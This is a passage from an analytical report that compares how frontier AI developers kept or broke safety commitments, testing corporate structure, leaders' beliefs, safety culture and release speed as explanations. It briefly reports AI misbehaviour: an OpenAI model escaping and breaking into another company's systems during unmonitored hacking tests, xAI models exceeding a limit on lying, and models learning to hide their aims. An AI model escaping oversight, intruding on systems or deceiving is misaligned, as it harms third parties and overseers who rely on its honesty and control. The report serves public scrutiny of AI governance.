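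**Google DeepMind** has no such body. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. The Future of Life Institute still finds it unclear who inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

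**Meta** and **xAI** have simpler structures. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. xAI was founded in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. It merged into SpaceX on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk will be able to control the election of the whole board, and Moneywise reports that he will hold about 79% of the votes after the listing. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

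The grades in the table come from the institute's July 2026 index. Alibaba Cloud got a D- for governance, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs. The two companies with mission-protecting structures come first, which seems to support the theory, but the grades are a poor measure of structure because only one of the four governance indicators concerns a company's structure and mandate. The other three concern whistleblowing, where Meta's treatment of a former employee counted against it.

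### Why a structure might make promises credible

Once a company has a dangerous model, keeping a promise to hold it back costs money, and in an ordinary company shareholders can replace directors who insist on keeping it. Outsiders who foresee this have little reason to believe the promise. This particular reason for doubt disappears if someone other than the shareholders chooses the directors and the law allows those directors to sacrifice profit.

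Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents Anthropic's design as a legal structure that could commit the company to safety while investors still earned profits. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that public benefit status alone would not do this, because it permits directors to balance the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The trust was supposed to supply that accountability.

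The argument is sound, but it covers only pressure from shareholders. Employees who own stock also gain from a release, as do executives who want to beat a rival. The legal difference is also smaller than it looks. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so directors of an ordinary corporation have wide freedom to delay a product they consider dangerous. Google and Meta could therefore keep a promise to pause without any special legal status.

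Protection from shareholders is not enough to make a developer's promises credible. A controlling founder is at least as well protected from shareholders as any trust, yet Musk's promises are not among the most credible in the industry.

### Companies with similar structures

OpenAI and Anthropic have had the same legal form since October 2025, and in both companies a body with a public mission chooses most of the directors. Their records since then differ nonetheless. The disputes over OpenAI have been more serious, but Anthropic removed its pause pledge outright, while OpenAI still promises to halt development at its highest threshold.

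Inflection is also a public benefit corporation, yet it scored less than half as much as Anthropic in the White House study. It also missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, which Microsoft, an ordinary listed company, met. The comparison is imperfect because Inflection lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and had less reason to write policies for frontier models afterwards. Still, being a public benefit corporation was not enough to ensure that Inflection kept its commitment.

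Founder control doesn't predict breaches any better. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and xAI's parent. Google and Meta have no clear breach on record, and xAI does, so founder control alone doesn't explain xAI's breach.

Evidence from other industries gives little reason to expect benefit corporation status to make much difference. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he checked were publishing the reports on their public purpose that state laws required. The study covered mostly small companies soon after the first such laws passed, so it can't show how an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars will behave. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires even less, since a public benefit corporation there must report to its shareholders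 every two years but need not publish anything.

### Before and after a change

OpenAI is the best case for comparing one company's record before and after a change of structure. Since July 2023 it has had six reported breaches or disputed lapses, not counting promises it weakened. Three came in the 27 months before the October 2025 restructuring and three in the 13 months after it. The later rate is about twice the earlier one, but even if the underlying rate had not changed, there would be about a 30% chance of at least three of the six falling in the later period.

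Other things changed as well. OpenAI's models became much better at hacking, which made the escape of July 2026 possible. California's SB 53 took effect two months after the restructuring and gave critics a law to cite in two of the three later disputes. OpenAI also behaved best in the later period, when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of the new structure from everything else that changed.

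xAI's loss of public benefit status can't be tested at all. It gave up the status shortly before it signed the Seoul commitments, its first promises to governments, so there is no earlier record to compare.

xAI's merger with SpaceX is more useful evidence. Before it, xAI published its framework late and broke its limit on lying. Afterwards, xAI reported on new models more fully and regularly, but it also removed the limit. The new framework took effect on 30 June 2026, four weeks after SpaceX's amended filing for a share offering. No evidence supports the idea that the offering motivated the removal, though a company about to face public shareholders might not want a published limit that it could break. Much of the staff had also changed. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*, the week after the merger, that six of xAI's twelve founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and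 safety.

Anthropic's case is the hardest for the theory to explain. In February 2026, with the trust in place, the company dropped its pause pledge, the promise its structure was best suited to protect. Under the old policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. Perhaps the trustees objected and lost, or didn't examine the change closely. But they may also have agreed with Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, which directors with a duty to a mission can accept in good conscience.

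So a structure that protects a mission doesn't necessarily protect any particular promise. It may even make promises easier to drop, because the directors can justify the change as serving the mission, a justification unavailable to a company that openly pursues profit. A structure that protected promises might, for example, require the trust's consent to any weakening of the safety framework and make the trustees publish their reasons.

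### Has any structure overruled the executives?

It would be good evidence that these structures work if a board, trust or foundation had stopped a release, but there is no known case of this. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a decision by management. A veto could have happened in private, since companies seldom explain who decided against a product.

In the boldest known use of a mission-protecting structure, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The dismissal was not about a particular release. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him then left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but couldn't uphold its decision against employees and investors who were ready to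 take the company's value elsewhere.

At Anthropic, a similar alliance would have a formal way to prevail. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the share-offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. One argument for this arrangement is that a few trustees with no stake in the company could also make a terrible mistake. But the trust is weakest when the founders and staff agree, which is when an outside check would matter most. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four members in October were the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist.

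Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closer to a counterexample. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk. Courts have since split on that designation, and the case continues.

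Anthropic held to its limits despite serious consequences, and directors who answered to ordinary shareholders might have given way. But the public accounts credit the refusal to the company's leaders, not to the trust. Anthropic also dropped its pause pledge in the same month, so the same structure allowed it to keep one difficult limit and abandon another.

### What does a stock market listing change?

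Public listings will give outside shareholders very little influence at Anthropic and SpaceX, although a listing usually gives them more. Anthropic told investors that buyers of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic defends this as protecting its mission, but the arrangement is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

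The founders' control at Anthropic may not last. Their special share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so outsiders will need several elections to replace the board. Meanwhile, Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. It has also created a two-member board committee on safety and risk.

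Going public forces companies to disclose more. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admitted that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline" as the models get better at hiding their aims. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. SpaceX's reported warnings about Grok are more ordinary. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company warned that modes with fewer safety filters could attract regulators and harm its reputation. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's sexualised images.

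These warnings are weak evidence about conduct. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later claim they were misled, and even a frank warning doesn't commit a company to reducing the danger. The filings can also omit facts that matter for safety. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports an investor group's complaint that SpaceX had not mentioned Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that such documents contain little about the risks to people other than investors and calls for a second prospectus written for the public.

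The filings also don't predict what a company will do. Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's that the company would slow its most advanced work only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed its next big training run.

The listing may have improved Anthropic's safety reporting in one case. The company used an amended share-offering document to change its August position and announce that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Misleading investors can cost a company far more than California's maximum fine, so its lawyers had good reason to be careful. But METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, which may better explain the change.

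A listing also makes the mission slightly easier to enforce in court. In Delaware, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose only if they together own at least 2% of its shares. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion. Few safety campaigners could raise that much, so the lower threshold would help the many who could find an investor with $2 million. Such a lawsuit would probably still fail, because courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. People who own no shares can't sue on these grounds.

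Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its legal form. Such a discount would mean that these investors expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit at least occasionally, but it would be hard to distinguish from a discount for the founders' control.

Anthropic's contracts may limit its freedom to pause more than its new shareholders do. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. The rest will have to come from customers, lenders and investors, all of whom will want new models. The trust can protect directors who order a long pause from being voted out, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power.

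## Do leaders' beliefs and safety culture explain the differences?

No board or trust is known to have overruled a chief executive on a release, so executives and their staff have made these decisions. A leader who thinks AI could kill everyone might be more likely to keep safety promises than one who doubts it. But company-wide habits might matter more, such as whether engineers report problems and whether anyone acts on their reports.

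### What the leaders have said

The table lists six leaders' statements alongside their companies' ranks in the July 2026 index. Most come from the Future of Life Institute's evidence for the index. The September 2026 statements, except Zuckerberg's, come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

| Leader | Earlier statements | Statements in 2026 | Company's rank out of nine |
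|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023: AI could enable the creation of biological weapons within two to three years | September: rogue AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months | 1 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015: AI will "most likely" lead to the end of the world. 2025: the change will feel "impressive but manageable" | September: "we need to pace the frontier" | 2 |
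| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2023: the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | September: Amodei's call for a slower pace is "correct" in direction | 3 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2024: deception by AI is among the "longer-term theoretical risks" | September: market incentives will make AI safe | 4 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2014: AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Spring: AI "could kill us all". September: "Dario is right" | 7 |
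| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | 2024: the debate about existential risk is "ill defined" | February: warnings are often "distraction tactics" | 9 |

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. In January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Zuckerberg's views are harder to classify. In 2024 he said that worrying about biological weapons made sense, and that he lost sleep over an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reported his argument in September 2026 that developers have a "strong natural incentive" to align AI agents, because nobody will want agents that don't do what they ask. He also said that each company should make its own technology safe, according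 to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026). The incentive he describes gives developers a reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but not to stop a model from helping a customer with a weapon, because a model that gives such help is doing what the customer asked.

### Do worried leaders keep more promises?

Four of the six leaders have repeatedly warned of catastrophe, while Zuckerberg and Mensch have mostly played down the risk. Their companies rank fourth and last of the six, which is weak evidence that leaders' beliefs explain the differences. If the rankings were random, these two companies would do at least this badly 13% of the time (in 2 of the 15 possible pairs of positions). The index also rewards companies whose leaders talk openly about extreme risks, so it partly measures the beliefs that are supposed to explain the rankings.

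The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is a cleaner test. Mistral missed the deadline, as the theory predicts. But Meta met it, and xAI produced only a draft full of placeholders. Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, eight months after its chief executive signed a call to ban superintelligence.

Musk is the hardest case for the theory. He has warned about AI since 2014, and his warnings seem sincere, since in 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all opposed. Yet xAI released Grok 4 without a system card and twice exceeded its own limit on lying by its models, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Musk also controls the company, so no shareholder could have stopped him from acting on his fears. Perhaps he fears AI but doubts that system cards and test limits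 make it safer. If so, outsiders can infer little about a company's safety practices from how worried its leader is unless they also know which remedies the leader believes in.

People who think leaders' beliefs matter usually cite Amodei. Anthropic leads the index in five of its six categories and has reported lapses that nobody else could have found. But it removed its pause pledge in February 2026, a month after Amodei warned of civilisation-level damage. The institute says the leadership's conviction and the company's commitments "have begun to move in opposite directions".

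Altman's tone has changed over the years, which allows a comparison within one company. He gave some of his starkest warnings in 2023, including one of "lights out for all of us". That July, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, a pledge it probably broke. By 2025 he sounded more optimistic, and OpenAI faced disputes over late and missing system cards. In 2026 OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra five weeks before Altman joined the call for a slower pace. His warnings therefore coincided with both good and bad conduct.

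Meta provides better evidence for the theory, though the change in beliefs came from a new AI chief rather than from Zuckerberg. In 2025 the company reorganised its AI leadership under Alexandr Wang, who had co-written a paper warning that superintelligent AI could help rogue actors make biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. Meta has since paid more attention to catastrophic risks, and its April 2026 framework covers more dangers than the old one. Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout, so a change of ownership can't explain the improvement. But Wang's beliefs may have made little difference, because California's SB 53 had just taken effect and Meta was moving to closed models.

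Mensch and Mistral fit the theory well. Mistral's smaller size doesn't seem to explain its missing framework, because Cohere and Magic are also small and both published one.

### How worry can justify racing

A leader can be terrified of AI and still want to build it as fast as possible. Suppose the chief executive of Halden AI, the invented company from the first section, believes that whoever builds superhuman AI first will determine how safe it is. The chief executive also considers Halden's only rival careless.

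| | Halden races | Halden pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Halden is first | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe if Halden is first | 10% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if the rival is first | 30% | 30% |
| Overall risk | 20% | 27.5% |

Pausing makes Halden's own model safer but raises the overall risk, because the rival will probably win. Greater worry strengthens the case for racing. If every risk in the table doubles, racing carries a 40% risk and pausing 55%, so the advantage of racing grows from 7.5 to 15 percentage points.

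The argument depends on the rival being much more careless than Halden. If both are equally careful, racing carries a 10% risk and pausing 9.5%. The argument also ignores that racing may make both companies less careful. If that adds ten percentage points to the risk from each, racing carries a 30% risk, which is worse than pausing. Any leader can make this argument by assuming their own company is the more careful one, but they can't all be right.

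Staff at Anthropic have described this reasoning themselves. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic had made a similar argument when it removed its pause pledge.

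In his September essay, Amodei tries to limit how far this reasoning goes. He accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. So he also wants agreements with rival governments, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. One of the hardest to reach would be a "speed limit" on AI that develops improved versions of itself. He argues that slowing this process from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer.

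This suggests a more precise version of the theory, in which worried leaders keep promises to test and report, which hardly slow them down, but loosen promises to stop, which could lose them the lead. Anthropic fits this version well. But Meta, whose leader is less worried, also loosened its promise to stop, and xAI broke a promise about honesty that it could have kept with little sacrifice.

### Do the leaders mean it?

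The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It therefore considers stated commitments an unreliable guide to safety practice.

OpenAI is the clearest example. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license advanced AI, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped start a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such group, and it endorsed a frontier safety bill in Illinois.

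At Google, the divergence is partly between Hassabis, who compares AI's dangers to those of nuclear energy, and Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company and said in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, and trade groups that represent Google have opposed later state bills. None of this lobbying broke a safety commitment, but it makes public statements a poor measure of what a company's leaders will do.

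The same doubt applies to the statements of 12 September 2026, when Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed a slower pace within nine hours. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the call was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election ploy.

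Both companies have since made sacrifices. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed its next big training run. Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Outsiders can check that promise by asking who the evaluators are. Musk said "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything.

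Four leaders now state nearly the same beliefs, yet their companies' records range from the best in the index to one of the worst. That makes stated beliefs less useful for explaining the differences.

### What counts as safety culture?

"Safety culture" can mean almost anything, so it needs signs that outsiders can observe:

- Staff can raise concerns without losing their jobs or their money.
- Safety teams have enough people and computing power.
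- The company reports its own lapses before outsiders find them.

There is hardly any comparable evidence on how many people and how much computing power developers devote to safety. When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked how many technical staff worked on safety, OpenAI named eight teams and projects but gave no headcount, and Z.ai answered "10+". The best evidence on computing power is still the reported treatment of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ended in 2024.

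#### Whistleblowing policies

The institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and survey answers. The last two columns show the criteria most relevant to broken commitments.

| Company | Policy public? | Overall score | Protects staff who report that the company misled outsiders | Secrecy agreements can't block safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
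| Anthropic | In part, since early 2026 | 5.7 | 10 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 10 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | 5.4 | 2 | 7 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 10 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

xAI, Mistral and Z.ai, which have some of the worst records, also have some of the worst scores. But the institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so the scores partly measure openness. The top three are only 0.3 points apart, which is far too little to explain why their records differ.

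OpenAI's score of 2 is a serious weakness, because an employee who thinks the company has broken a public promise will often be alleging that it misled people. However, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. A 2024 open letter by current and former AI company staff, quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, complained that ordinary protections cover only illegal activity, and the policy addresses that complaint.

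Anthropic has published its policy on violations of its safety framework but keeps its general whistleblowing policy internal. It also scored zero for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, where OpenAI and Google scored 10. No company scored above zero for measuring whether its system works, for example by tracking retaliation. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, found no company that published the outcomes of its cases.

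A good whistleblowing policy is also weaker evidence of culture than it used to be, because a company may now have one only to comply with the law. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

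#### Why people left

Safety staff have left OpenAI in protest more often than they have left its rivals. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he said his team had been "struggling for compute." A month later, 11 of the 13 people behind the open letter were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. The company cited sexual discrimination as the reason, and the timing alone doesn't show retaliation.

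Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism until 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within a week of each other that February. In September, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff had and were racing anyway.

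The reaction inside Anthropic is better evidence about its culture than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both presumably expected to keep their jobs, whereas a former xAI engineer alleges in his lawsuit that the company fired him for raising concerns internally. Staff at other developers have spoken up too. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development.

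#### Who reports the lapses?

A company can write a whistleblowing policy to impress reviewers, but reporting its own failures has a downside for the company. The table compares what five companies disclosed with what outsiders noticed.

| Company | Disclosed by the company | Noticed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four testing lapses; unauthorised access during hacking tests | A quietly dropped promise to define the next safety level; the Mythos discussion that came out weeks after partners got access |
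| OpenAI | The July 2026 escape and the missing monitoring; accidental grading of models' written reasoning | Late and missing system cards; missing risk tiers |
| Google DeepMind | A small undocumented change to Gemini 3.1 Pro | A late model card; the Deep Think update |
| Meta | None known | Missing test results for Llama 4 |
| xAI | Two results over its limit on lying, without mentioning the limit | A missed deadline; a finding removed from a system card |

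Disclosures are the best evidence of a company's safety culture when they reveal things outsiders couldn't have discovered. The right-hand column is weak evidence, since anyone can see that a document is missing. Anthropic's disclosure of its four testing lapses is the best example. OpenAI's disclosure of the escape is weaker evidence, because its models had attacked another company that could have gone public itself. Its May 2026 admission about grading is better evidence, because OpenAI found that mistake in its own training and published it along with the fix.

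Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very small changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card. It also said it didn't count 3.1 Pro as a "new" flagship under its safety framework, which helps to explain why it saw nothing wrong with releasing the Deep Think update without a card.

Meta's empty cell could mean that it had no hidden lapses or that it didn't report them. Self-reporting therefore counts in favour of Anthropic and OpenAI, but a lack of it doesn't prove that other developers have a bad safety culture.

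### Is culture just another name for the record?

A fair test of whether safety culture explains conduct would measure culture first and look at conduct afterwards. It is circular to cite xAI's breach of its limit on lying as proof of a poor safety culture and then use that culture to explain the breach.

Whistleblowing policies allow a rough version of that test, and they fail it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that Anthropic had no public policy in November 2025, though Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that the company was preparing to publish one. xAI told the institute, in the survey behind *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that its policy was private. AIWI's table listed OpenAI as the only one of six developers with a fully public policy. If a public policy were a good sign of culture, OpenAI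 should have had the best record in 2026, but it had the most serious disputes.

Staff departures were a better sign of later problems. Leike complained in 2024 that OpenAI gave safety work too few resources, and two years later the company was not monitoring a model that broke into another company's systems. But one correct warning is weak evidence, and OpenAI's staff, models and rules had all changed by then.

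Counting complaints can also mislead, because a company that hires people who care about safety may both behave better and face more protests from its staff. Suppose one company has 200 safety researchers and 5% resign in protest, while another has ten and half of them do. The first has ten public resignations and the second has five, although researchers at the second are ten times as likely to resign. No one from Meta or xAI signed the 2024 open letter, which could mean that staff there were content, were afraid, or mostly didn't work on catastrophic risk.

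The content of complaints is therefore more informative than their number. Leike complained about computing power, on which OpenAI had made a specific promise. Coxon objected to the race itself, which none of Anthropic's commitments rules out. His resignation is good evidence that some insiders think the company is reckless, but it doesn't show that Anthropic breaks its commitments.

### What each explanation adds

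Musk and Amodei both say that AI could destroy humanity, but their companies differ on nearly every sign of safety culture. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy scores 5.7 and xAI's 1.0. Anthropic published a list of its testing lapses, while xAI removed an unwelcome finding from a system card without announcing it. So even when an outsider knows what a leader believes, knowing the company's culture helps a good deal in predicting its behavior, especially whether it will do easy but tedious things such as publishing documents on time and admitting small mistakes.

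Knowing leaders' beliefs helps less if you already know a company's culture. Google and Meta have similar records on clear breaches, even though Hassabis is far more worried about AI risk than Zuckerberg. But beliefs do help explain why a company with many signs of a good culture would give up its most demanding promise. Anthropic's staff can criticise it in public, and it reports its own failures, but it dropped its pause pledge because its leaders thought that pausing while others continued could make a catastrophe more likely. Nobody was hiding anything, so a better reporting system wouldn't have changed that decision.

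The two explanations also overlap. Worried leaders tend to attract worried staff, who build the safety teams and write the detailed policies, so some of what looks like culture may be a delayed effect of a founder's beliefs. Founders' beliefs don't always have this effect. They didn't at xAI, where two co-founders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

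## Do product strategy and release speed explain the differences?

Even a company with worried leaders and a good reporting system has launch dates to meet, and keeping a safety promise can mean postponing a product. Companies that release models more often, or have rivals close behind, may therefore break more promises. If so, lapses should cluster around launches, especially hurried ones, and the companies that release models fastest should have the worst records.

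### Did the lapses happen at launches?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had a combined total of 16 breaches, missed deadlines and disputed or possible lapses in 2025 and 2026. Twelve of the 16 concerned a model release.

| Lapse | Date | Days since the company's previous major release | Release by another of the five in the previous 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: late card for Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 2 | None |
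| Google: late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 48 | None |
| Meta: thin card for Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 120 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI: no card for GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 | Llama 4 |
| xAI: late card for Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 142 | None |
| xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 over the limit on lying | 26 August 2025 | 48 | None |
| xAI: Grok 4 Fast over the same limit | 19 September 2025 | 24 | None |
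| OpenAI: disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6, the same day |
| Google: no card for the Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | 86 | GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic: late risk discussion of Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 61 | Unclear, since partners had the model weeks earlier |
| OpenAI: missing risk tiers | June–September 2026 | Three launches | Unclear |
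| Meta: late report on Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 15–44 | Gemini 4 Argon |

The other four cases had nothing to do with a launch. xAI published only a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for the final version that May. OpenAI failed to monitor a model during a test, and Anthropic allegedly understated how fast its research was going.

Twelve of the 16 lapses happened around a launch, but this is weaker evidence of rushing than it seems, because most checkable promises come due then. A system card, for example, can't be late until the model is released. Lapses would therefore cluster around launches even if no company had rushed.

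The timing of rivals' releases is a better test, and it does not support the theory. Five of the ten cases with clear dates came within two weeks after a release by another of the five companies. But these companies made at least 37 major releases in about 700 days, so we would expect roughly five by chance. Including DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out 13 days before Deep Research, would raise the count to six, but also the number expected by chance.

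Longer gaps between releases didn't guarantee better documents either. Grok 4 came out 142 days after Grok 3, the longest gap in the table, and still had no system card. xAI's two breaches did come after short gaps, but it published the failing test results itself, so it already knew about the problem and needed more time only to fix it.

OpenAI and Anthropic released competing coding models on 5 February 2026, so both were under the same pressure from a rival. OpenAI was accused of breaking California law with its launch, while Anthropic's launch led to no comparable dispute. However, Anthropic replaced its whole safety policy 19 days after the launch.

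Companies also weakened several commitments close to model launches. Anthropic narrowed its security promise eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3, a stronger model. Meta announced its new framework on the same day as Muse Spark. Companies may prefer to announce related things together, though Anthropic's change also removed a rule that Opus 4 might have broken.

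### Lapses per release

The next table counts each new numbered version or newly named flagship once, however many sizes it came in. It counts OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini as one release. The 2026 figures are minimums for every company except OpenAI.

| Company | Major releases, 2025 | Major releases, 2026 | Lapses at launches | Lapses per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.10 |
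| xAI | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Meta | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Google | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

OpenAI has the most lapses but also the most releases, and only Anthropic has fewer lapses per release. The two companies that release fastest have the two lowest rates, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The order of the other four developers means little. If Google made three releases that aren't in the table, its rate would fall from 0.50 to 0.29. If each of OpenAI's three launches without risk tiers were counted as a separate lapse, its rate would rise to 0.50. Anthropic's lead is larger, but if lapses were equally likely at every release, Anthropic would have one lapse or none by chance about one time in eight. The rates also don't account for how serious each lapse was.

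Speed may still matter within a single company. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, describes OpenAI as releasing models "at breakneck speed" in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more GPT-6 models within weeks. It had planned another flagship for October, but cancelled it after it did badly in alignment tests, even though one would expect a company on such a schedule to cut corners.

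### Shorter tests

There is more direct evidence that speed affects safety work at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had previously allowed months (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025).

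Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4 and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. With o3, they might have had less than a week. A person who knew about the o3 tests said that testing had been more thorough when the technology "was less important". In 2024, OpenAI had reportedly sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

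OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of the tests, and that it had tested its models for catastrophic risks and reduced those risks. The claim about time is plausible for part of the work, since a program can put thousands of harmful requests to a model overnight. More people can also speed up human testing. Ten testers could finish Halden's 200 hours of attacks on its filter in less than three working days.

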